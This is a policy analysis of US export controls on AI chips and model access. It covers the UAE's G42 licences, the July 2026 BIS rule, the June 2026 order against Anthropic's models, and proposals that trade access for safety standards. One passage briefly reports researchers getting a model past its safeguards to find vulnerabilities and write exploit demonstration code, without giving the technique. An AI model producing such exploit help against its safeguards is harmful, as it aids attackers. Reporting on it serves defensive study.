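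G42 responded that its security controls were designed to "meet and exceed license conditions". Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives had traveled to Washington repeatedly that year to make their case. Semafor judged that they had little room to negotiate because G42's protocols already matched industry standards. If so, stricter security could not have won the license, and the remaining bargaining was about other things, such as investment. The risk analyst Rachel Ziemba suggested another explanation, that the Trump administration might have lacked the staff time to process the licenses.

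On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish these, and added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so the parties may not have settled the details when it announced the approval.

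The approval covered far fewer chips than the companies had wanted. G42 got about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had sought, or 7% of the reported annual total for the UAE. Humain had advertised 600,000 chips over three years. The three Just Security analysts cite reports that the Commerce Department acted only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. G42 (2025) promised to match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE.

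Deliveries were also slow. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first chips would bring the initial 200 megawatts of the campus online. By early July only a "first batch" of unstated size had arrived. Humain had received at least some of its chips the previous December.

### What the Regulated Technology Environment does

The Regulated Technology Environment is the set of controls that G42 applies to data centers holding US chips. G42 says the chips approved in November 2025 would run under these controls. The conditions in the November license are secret, so the controls are the best public evidence of what the United States asked of G42.

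Semafor reports that G42's data centers use only Western-made hardware, to prevent China from gaining hidden access. The computing equipment is physically separate from systems such as cameras and cooling, to keep attackers from getting in through a poorly protected camera or thermostat. It uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard. G42 screens customers, staff and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working at the sites.

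G42 also records what happens inside the data centers and looks for anomalies in real time. Unusual patterns of computing use might reveal, for example, that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. To address this risk, the AI Diffusion Framework would have required permission for training runs above a threshold. G42's system would at most detect such a run, and the published descriptions do not cover what G42 would have to do next.

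G42 also says the controls are in line with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. This is a looser standard than the framework's FedRAMP High requirement, which draws on the same catalog but came with a yearly outside assessment. Al Otaiba promised audits and outside validation, but G42 does not name an auditor or report any findings in its description.

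In early 2026 G42 announced a plan to add a "common operating picture", which would continuously show where each US chip was, who controlled it and whether its use was authorized. The company also intends to track computing use cryptographically. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February that G42 had agreed to build the system so that US officials could confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. He called the system "unprecedented" and thought other countries might adopt it.

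Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a State Department account of a March 26 meeting between the two governments. The department said that the Regulated Technology Environment was already operational but that G42 and its US partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. It also reaffirmed the UAE's access to US chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

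All of these are security standards, and none requires G42 to test the models that it trains or hosts.

### The rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced case-by-case licensing with a list. It published the change in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile concerns, to A:5, which includes close US partners.

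Removing the UAE from D:4 would by itself have freed chip sales to the whole country, because BIS had a policy of not enforcing the worldwide license requirement. An ordinary Emirati company would have been in the same position as a Polish one. BIS therefore wrote that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, with an exception, central to the bargain, for chips whose final recipient and every end user were on a list of approved buyers.

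The rule also made some of the same buyers eligible for a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers military items, some satellites, and equipment for industries such as oil and nuclear power.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | Yes | None |
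| G42 and Core42 | No license needed | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed | Yes | None |
| MGX | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
| Other buyers | License needed | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. Any other company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record.

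The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, and the list attaches no security or reporting conditions to G42's approval. BIS estimated that exporters would file about 50 fewer license applications a year across all the goods that the rule covers, saving them only $950 in paperwork. But BIS had also used licenses to impose its conditions.

BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. It noted that the UAE has its own export control system and that a BIS export control officer works there. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE also reaffirmed its earlier investment commitments, including matching investments in US AI infrastructure.

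### Did the conditions fall away?

Just Security analysts argue that G42 can now buy millions of chips and build some of the world's largest data centers without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments. The earlier licenses also limited remote access by Chinese companies, and those limits no longer apply. The analysts add that model weights may be easier to steal from Emirati data centers because the US government now has less legal authority and less visibility there. They find that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

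Other readings of the rule are more reassuring. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) concludes that it does not generally ease exports of advanced chips to the UAE, because most buyers still need a license. Approved buyers also remain subject to the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the export regulations, so an exporter still needs a license if, for example, it knows that the chips will serve a forbidden military use. Combs' *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and said the change would strengthen AI security.

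The controls in part 744 forbid certain transactions and punish companies that knowingly take part. A license condition can also require the recipient to do things, such as reporting on its chips or keeping a record of its customers. Without such reports, BIS must discover breaches itself, which lowers the chance of detection in the compliance test. BIS may lack the capacity to do this. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) notes that the head of BIS has called enforcement understaffed.

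The analysts are right that the rule reduced G42's obligations on paper, but the change may be smaller in practice. G42 has already built its controls, and it has a strong reason to keep them running because its approval is due to expire in April 2027. Morgan Lewis expects the compliance systems of companies like G42 to shape what the US government asks of others in the region. However, the rule does not require G42 to maintain the Regulated Technology Environment, and G42's incentive to do so could weaken once it has permanent approval.

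The gap in controls on remote access has narrowed since the analysts wrote. The November 2026 rule on remote access should also apply to G42, since the July rule did not exempt approved buyers from end-use controls. The November rule does not cover smaller amounts of rented computing power.

The analysts who say the UAE gave nothing new themselves cite reports that Emirati officials promised to make G42 a US company with mostly US owners. If that happens, it would be a much larger concession than another audit.

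### The Trump family's ties and the Iran war

Two other influences make it hard to tell why the UAE got access. One is money that reached the president's family. Shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, according to TNW. The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, had founded the cryptocurrency venture. The Just Security analysts put the price at half a billion dollars.

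MGX also used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which carries CNBC's reporting, notes both this investment and the July rule's promise to review MGX's applications favorably. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

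When Democrats raised the World Liberty purchase at the February hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion that it was part of a trade. He argued that the suggestion assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, whereas the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW reported in September 2026 that nobody had made a finding of improper conduct against any party.

The purchase came before the approvals, but so did the break with Huawei, the investment pledges and the work on security, and any of these could explain the approvals. The long delays of 2025 suggest that the purchase did not bring quick results. Even so, the mere suspicion that it influenced the approvals could lead a later administration to reopen the terms.

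BIS cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, as a reason for the upgrade. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, described the UAE as increasingly important to US strategy toward Iran. TNW, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. The upgrade therefore at least partly rewarded military help, so an AI security standard cannot fully explain it.

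The same war reduced the value of what the UAE received. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE early in the fighting. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline when the Just Security analysts wrote in the summer. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the G42 and OpenAI campus in Abu Dhabi. The analysts estimated that before the war, the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States.

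The analysts then modeled the effect of the war with fairly cautious assumptions: a six-month delay, a 10% rise in non-computing construction costs, and annual war insurance costing 0.5% of capital spending. Under these assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. In terms of the acceptance test, the war lowered *V*, the value of access, just as the conditions became lighter. It also exposed the risk of missile attack, which the Regulated Technology Environment's guards and encryption do not address.

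### The deadline of April 6, 2027

The authorization for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the July rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explains in its introduction to the rule, but not in the binding text, that the two companies must apply for renewed approval if they have not become US companies by then. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. It could refer to a majority of US shareholders, incorporation in the United States or a US parent.

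In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to TNW, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to US companies. The options included setting up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to discuss the talks, and no final decisions had been made. The company already has US investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but their minority stakes had not secured permanent access.

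US ownership of G42 would make the US government less reliant on withholding future chips as leverage, because a US parent answers to US courts and regulators for its conduct anywhere. It would also be a major concession for the UAE, because G42 is its national champion and the president's brother chairs it. TNW argues that ownership turns a license into a property right, but the reward might be less secure than that. The US companies' places on the list have no expiry date, but BIS can amend the regulation that grants them. G42 might also sell control before learning whether BIS accepts the new structure.

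Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf and partner countries, and the Just Security analysts predict that Saudi Arabia and Israel will seek similar treatment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the administration no longer intended to write a general replacement for the AI Diffusion Framework.

The UAE, Israel and Qatar were among nine partners that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States on November 15, 2026. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), the declaration records a "common understanding" of the sensitive technologies and infrastructure in AI supply chains and proposes five working groups, including ones on policy frameworks and supply chain cooperation. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain initiative for which G42 had offered its monitoring system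 as a model.

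## Making access to models conditional

The UAE agreements deal with chips, but most foreign users of American AI never buy chips. They want access to a model, which they can get in three ways. The developer can give them a copy of the weights. It can sell access to the model as a hosted service, which customers reach through a website or an application programming interface (API) that lets their software send requests to the model. Or a company can run the model in a data center in or near the customers' country.

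| Form of access | What the supplier can demand | What it can withdraw later |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Secure storage, staff checks and limits on copying, all agreed before delivery | New versions and support, but not the copy |
| Hosted service | Proof of identity, nationality or ownership, and limits on use that the developer can enforce on each request | The whole service, within hours |
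| Model in a data center abroad | The same conditions, plus building security and promises from the host government | The service, if the supplier's company runs the site and the host government does not interfere |

A supplier's control over a model hosted in a data center abroad depends on who runs the site. A US cloud company could shut the model down and erase the weights, unless the host government seized the servers first. If a local company runs the site, the developer has in effect handed over the weights, subject to a contract.

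Developers already refuse some customers without any government order. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, barred companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from China and other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. These policies exclude customers rather than set conditions for access, because a Chinese-owned company cannot qualify by adopting a standard.

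### The 2025 control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Framework (BIS, 2025) introduced the first US export control on model weights. It created a new control category, 4E091, for the most heavily trained closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, and required a license to send their weights to any country. The law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, gives the threshold as 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, which would take a cluster of 10,000 H100s about four months at full speed.

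BIS offered an exception that let companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies in the framework's top tier receive the weights without applying for a license. They could store the weights anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed states if the facility met the framework's three most demanding security paragraphs, which covered buildings and computer systems, attacks on AI systems, and staff vetting. The facility did not need to be a validated end user.

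BIS would presume denial for companies from all other countries. A German company could therefore have kept the weights of a leading US model in a secure data center in Warsaw, while a Polish company with identical security in the same city would almost certainly have been refused. Moving the servers to Germany would not have improved the Polish company's chances, because the test was where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. The framework let such a company earn a large allocation of chips by accepting security conditions, but offered no comparable option for weights.

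Companies outside the top tier could still use the models through a hosted service. BIS wrote that it would stop validated data centers from selling API access only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. The data centers could also adapt a controlled model for customers if the additional training took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original.

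The control left out open-weight models, and progress in those models would also have loosened the rules for closed ones. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching that model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations (an invented figure), a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would have been free to export, although it was above the original threshold. The publisher's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese company could have raised the threshold for US developers by releasing a strong open-weight model.

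According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, a new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad using advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. The rule also covered modified copies of those weights. Oddly, an Emirati company that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips would have needed a license to send the weights to one customer in Saudi Arabia, but not to post them publicly online.

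BIS expected cloud companies to help with enforcement. If a customer from outside the top tier rented computing power to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. A company that did not ask risked aiding a violation.

None of this took practical effect, because BIS never enforced the framework. The agency's November 2026 rule deleted 4E091 from the control list. According to Morrison Foerster, the same rule kept the worldwide controls on foreign-made chips. US export rules therefore still cover chips in detail but no longer have a category for model weights.

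### The order against Anthropic's models

While 4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced, the US government restricted foreign access to models by another method. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

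On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

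Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from other models.

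In a second letter, on June 26, the government exempted Mythos 5 from the order for "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Mayer Brown finds little precedent for the order. BIS had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that letting customers use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns the risk that technology will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and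 Russia, yet the order applied to every foreigner in the world.

The order came closer than 4E091 to tying foreign access to a safety standard, because it depended on how well the model resisted misuse. However, only the US developer could improve that resistance. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which affects users everywhere. The company promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its testers, and prompt reports of serious misuse. Anthropic describes these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, not as terms that the government imposed.

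Foreign customers and governments had no way to meet the order's requirements. Canada was a top-tier ally under 4E091, and its companies could have stored the weights themselves, but in June 2026 users in Canada lost access along with everyone else. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

### Vetted partners and allied institutes

Customers now get access to the most capable models through lists of approved users. The partners exempted on June 26 were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, numbering more than 100 according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. A foreign hospital or power company in the program therefore had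 to wait longer than its American counterparts, regardless of its security.

Similarly, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after sharing their names with officials, and called this a short-term step. An executive order of June 2 had already set up a review in which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but HSF Kramer doubts that developers will feel free to decline after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

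The restricted tier has outlasted the export order. In September 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). With a list of partners, a company can vet each applicant, limit the purposes for which it uses the model and monitor that use, which would be impractical for millions of customers. But Anthropic's account of the June events includes no criteria that a foreign applicant, or its government, could work toward.

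Allied governments have no stronger claim to access these models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' cooperation for access before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first release for which Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that the company declined to submit the model. About two months earlier, Anthropic had promised the US government expanded early access.

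No government is known to have offered another country's users access to a model on condition that they or their government adopt stated security or safety standards. The storage conditions in 4E091 would have been the nearest equivalent, but they applied to companies from countries the United States already trusted. The vetting of Mythos users makes access conditional at the level of a single organization. A bargain between states would require the supplier to publish what a recipient country must do and what its users would get in return.

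As a first step in that direction, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control that names the technical features of concern, so that all developers would know what triggers it. A published control would also give foreign governments something to negotiate about. By contrast, a letter to one company can change within days, as the June letters did.

### Hosted access as a lever

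In principle, hosted models should give a supplier state more leverage than chips. The recipient could lose all its access on any day, which should raise the loss *L* in the compliance test, and the developer can see some breaches in its own logs, which should raise the chance of detection *p*.

The June episode confirms that a cutoff can be fast, but it also shows how crude one can be. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but a US company ended up shutting down its newest product for Americans as well, for almost three weeks. A supplier that must hurt its own users to punish a foreign state will hesitate to do it. This weakness may be temporary. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, so it might be able to apply a future order more narrowly.

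A more lasting problem is that the users who lost access had broken no rule. The threat of losing access deters a breach only if recipients expect to keep their access by following the rules. If they might lose the service anyway because of a flaw that a third company finds, complying does less to protect their access, and they have less reason to do it.

Fear of a cutoff also lowers the value of access from the start. In the earlier example, access is worth 100 to the recipient, the conditions reduce that value by 10 and the best alternative is worth 60, leaving a margin of 30. An outage as long as June's, about 5% of a year, would reduce the value of access to 95 and the margin to a tolerable 25 if the recipient had no substitute ready. But a government that expects to lose the service a fifth of the time, perhaps during a dispute with Washington, would value it at 80 and have a margin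 of only 10. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss from a breach would then fall from 9 to 3.

Companies have similar worries. HSF Kramer advises businesses that depend on advanced AI to review their supply chains and contracts and to plan for a sudden loss of access. Each business that keeps a second provider ready slightly weakens the threat of withdrawing access. Preparing to replace a hosted model is also much cheaper than preparing to replace chips, since a customer can often redirect its software to another model, while a data center owner would have to buy and install new hardware. This partly offsets the advantage that access to a hosted model is easy to withdraw.

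Of the possible replacements, open-weight models are the hardest for a supplier state to control, because it cannot take back copies that have been downloaded. A government may choose a weaker open-weight model over a hosted one in exchange for certainty that it will keep access. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese model already matched Fable 5 on the one task that prompted the order, though Fable 5 could still be far better at other work.

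Conditional access should therefore give the most leverage for models with no close substitute. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A government that wanted to protect its banks and power grid might have accepted demanding terms for access. If access had later been cut off, the government would still have benefited from the flaws it had already repaired, and an attacker who had misused the model would have kept the exploits.

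A recipient state could ask for protection against a sudden cutoff, such as a guaranteed notice period or a copy of the model in a local data center run by a US company. Either would make the offer more attractive, so the supplier could ask for stricter standards in return. But a notice period would give a recipient that had broken the terms time to finish what it was doing, and a local copy would bring back the risks of theft and seizure that hosting in the United States avoids.

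## The case for conditional access

Supporters of conditional access want other countries to buy American AI, which earns money for US companies and draws governments away from Chinese suppliers. They also want to keep the most capable systems away from adversaries. These aims conflict, but supporters think a supplier can achieve much of both by selling only to buyers who accept safeguards.

Officials made a similar case when they announced the AI Diffusion Framework. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to protect the most advanced AI "while we continue to broadly share the benefits with partner countries". National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan expected the rule to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely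 allied countries while spreading American AI worldwide. Raimondo acknowledged to reporters that "no rule is perfect", according to Export Compliance Daily.

Officials preferred published terms partly because of their experience with the G42 deal. They considered it a success, but the talks took months and frustrated most of the parties. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explains that negotiating country by country seemed too cumbersome to extend to the rest of the world.

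Support for conditional access continued after the framework ended. In May 2025, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) still favored sorting countries into tiers, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland. They wanted to use chips as leverage for deals with swing states, the countries that both Washington and Beijing court. Two months later, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended continuing data center partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either from overtaking the US in computing power.

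### Why a supplier can ask for conditions

The argument begins with the shortage of chips, which makes it cheap to refuse a buyer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that buyers cannot escape the terms by stockpiling, because chips go out of date so quickly. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.)

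The best chips also come from few companies. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. These companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the chain's total value.

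Biden administration officials worried that Chinese companies would fill orders that the United States refused or delayed, but they concluded that China could not do this soon. According to the Carnegie Endowment commentary of January 2025, Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers outside China with its own advanced chips, and China was still importing and smuggling Western chips for its own use. Anthropic argued similarly in its 2025 comment on the framework that Chinese chips were nominally competitive but hard to produce in quantity and used much more power, so the United States would get the most leverage by acting immediately. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits when they lack chips, but others shared its view of the hardware.

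Supporters argue that recipients want chips more than they mind the conditions. Their best evidence is G42, which gave up its Chinese investments and Huawei equipment to get access to Nvidia chips. That is a strong example of one buyer accepting conditions, but G42 already needed a license for every purchase. A Polish company could buy the same chips freely before 2025, so it had no reason to accept conditions.

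The framework was meant to change that. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) attributes BIS's leverage to imposing a worldwide restriction first and granting exemptions afterwards. In the acceptance test, the restriction lowered *A*, the value of the buyer's best alternative, so the United States did not have to offer Polish buyers anything new.

Finally, security standards are cheaper to meet if they are set before data centers are built. The White House wanted security and trust standards in place while partners "build out their AI ecosystems". An owner can plan a new data center without windows in its server rooms or Chinese equipment in its racks, but must rebuild an existing one to make the same changes. G42, for example, bore the extra expense of removing hardware it had already installed. Harithas (2025) warns in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that data centers will naturally go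 where power is cheap and financial incentives are generous, and that such places may not reliably share US priorities. A supplier that waits may have to impose its standards on sites it would not have chosen.

The same reasoning applies to any feature that makers must build into the chips. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year. If every chip sold from today had a feature that helped inspectors, such chips would account for three-quarters of the stock after two years. If the requirement started a year later, they would account for only half of the stock at the same two-year mark.

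In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview, President Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan argued for setting standards early. He said that "you can go faster when you go safer" and cited the railroads, where accidents fell and trains sped up after companies and the government agreed on safety standards. But the railroad companies helped write those standards, and Buchanan was defending mostly voluntary rules inside the United States, so his example supports early standards more than it supports one country setting them for another.

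Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, applies the argument about timing to the November 2025 approvals. Soliman calls them a "plug-and-play" framework that other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia could adopt, and expects clear standards to steer emerging markets toward US technology. That would require the United States to publish the terms, but the Commerce Department kept G42's conditions secret, so a company in Kenya could not have prepared to meet them.

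### Trading access for safety standards

Officials used this reasoning to justify security standards, but it could support safety standards too. The case for safety standards might even be stronger, because they would burden fewer recipients. Under security standards, every data center that holds advanced chips has to pay for guards and staff checks, but a hospital or bank that only runs models trained elsewhere would pay nothing under a requirement to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

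Such proposals draw partly on a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance by O'Keefe, Belfield, Heim and others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes its argument that computing power is a "particularly effective point of intervention". The 2024 paper argues that governments could use computing power to see who is developing powerful AI, direct resources toward beneficial uses and enforce bans on reckless ones. A bargain over access could in principle serve all three purposes at once.

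O'Keefe, Belfield and Gomes have each proposed using access in this way. A fourth proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would use access to support a ban on developing AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | What members gain | What happens to a state that stays out |
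|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Member states negotiate it and an international body issues it | The body's experts, other members and powerful states' intelligence services | Help such as subsidized models, computing capacity and cash | It loses access to frontier chips and large-scale cloud computing |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | An International AI Agency | The agency, remotely at first and later on site | The right to import the best chips in large quantities, and shared research | It cannot import large quantities of the best chips until it complies |
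| Safety-conditioned exports (Gomes) | States, through a multilateral body | Mechanisms in the chips, regional authorities and auditors | Easier exports for chipmakers and funded projects for poorer countries | Gomes sets penalties for violators but no separate rule for states that never join |
| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | A council led by the United States and China | Coalition inspectors and each government's own intelligence services | Security benefits and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | It faces chip export controls and possibly sanctions |

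O'Keefe's plan would regulate AI safety, share the benefits of AI, and deny dangerous systems to outsiders. Each member state would regulate its own developers to a common standard, because O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their companies directly. The standard would cover only catastrophic risks. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release, and models without such abilities would fall under ordinary national law. Poorer members would help decide what they receive in return for accepting the rules.

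A state could take its share of the benefits and then leave. O'Keefe notes that a defecting state might keep computing hardware and model weights, so a hosted service would be safer to share. O'Keefe also fears that governments will be lenient with their national champions. G42 illustrates this risk because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

Belfield would build the institutions in stages over years or decades. Suppliers would first record every transfer of the best chips in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Audits would come next, then security features on the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only after those steps. The safety standards would come from domestic rules that members had already adopted, such as requirements to assess a frontier model's risks before training it and to test it before release.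 The agreement would cover under 1% of high-end chips, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected.

Belfield expects supplier states to join out of self-interest, because a country that regulates its own developers will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercuts its rules, just as governments resent tax havens. The weak point is the agency, which Belfield hoped would grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes. It would need legal powers that those institutes lack. They still depend on developers' goodwill, as the British one found with Mythos 5.1.

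Gomes proposes lighter export restrictions for chipmakers that build certified, tamper-resistant verification into their chips, which would give them a commercial reason to cooperate. At first, the hardware would log large training runs, tie copies of the most capable models to approved installations and report at regular intervals. A chip that missed a report would lose some of its functions but keep working. Gomes also describes penalties for violators that escalate from extra monitoring to loss of access to computing power.

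These first rules would not restrict what anyone trains or deploys, so they would give governments information without making any model safer. Later, the hardware would also attest that developers had completed agreed safety evaluations before deployment. Gomes concedes that proving such claims at scale without exposing a developer's secrets is still a research problem. Older chips without the mechanisms would also stay in use for years.

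Scher and colleagues ask far more of the supplier states. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the level at which the Diffusion Framework required permission, so the leading US and Chinese companies would have to stop training larger models. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Access to infrastructure for permitted uses would help persuade other countries to join. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

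### The recipients' objection

Recipients complain that one state sets the terms, can change them later and favors some countries over others. A Council on Foreign Relations article on US strategy in the Gulf reports that many of the roughly 150 middle-tier countries were "furious" about the framework, particularly the Gulf powers, which have deep economic and military ties to the United States.

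Some of the anger was over how countries were ranked. The middle tier included India and 19 of NATO's 32 members, which the United States has promised to defend. The Carnegie Endowment commentary warned on the day of the announcement that other nations might see responsible security rules as "the coercive imposition of U.S. values". The Trump administration cited the insult to these countries as one of its reasons for dropping the framework.

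The terms were unequal in substance too. An operator needed US permission to train a frontier model in Poland or India but not in the United States. The framework gained its leverage by taking away free access, so many buyers had to earn back something they already had. A Polish minister could reasonably have called that a threat, though it took the form of an offer. But the Carnegie commentary predicted that the rule would have little effect on most countries, because few had the ambition and capacity to build major AI data centers.

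Brazil was also in the middle tier. Gomes, an adviser to the government of its Federal District, bases the objection on dependence. Gomes argues that restrictions without a governed alternative push countries toward foreign cloud services or providers beyond Western oversight, and that even a safety scheme could leave poorer countries using a verification system they have no power to govern. Some analysts who see computing power as a good lever share this concern. Gomes cites Heim's observation that a remote off-switch would deter even allies from buying chips that had one.

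The complaint about revocable access has its clearest example in the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. Graylin and Rosenwasser open with the order when they argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. A government can accept strict terms if it knows what they are, but it is much harder to build a hospital system or a power grid around a service that can be cut off by letter in one evening.

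### Would joint rules answer it?

Advocates of the treaty proposals reply that the problem is that a single supplier decides. O'Keefe expects allies to want formal procedures that check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members. Belfield points out that states outside the agreement could gain access by meeting the standard, whereas current controls offer a country such as China no comparable route. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, record every enforcement action in a log open to independent audit, and let the rules lapse unless members renewed them. Regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, would check compliance in their own regions.

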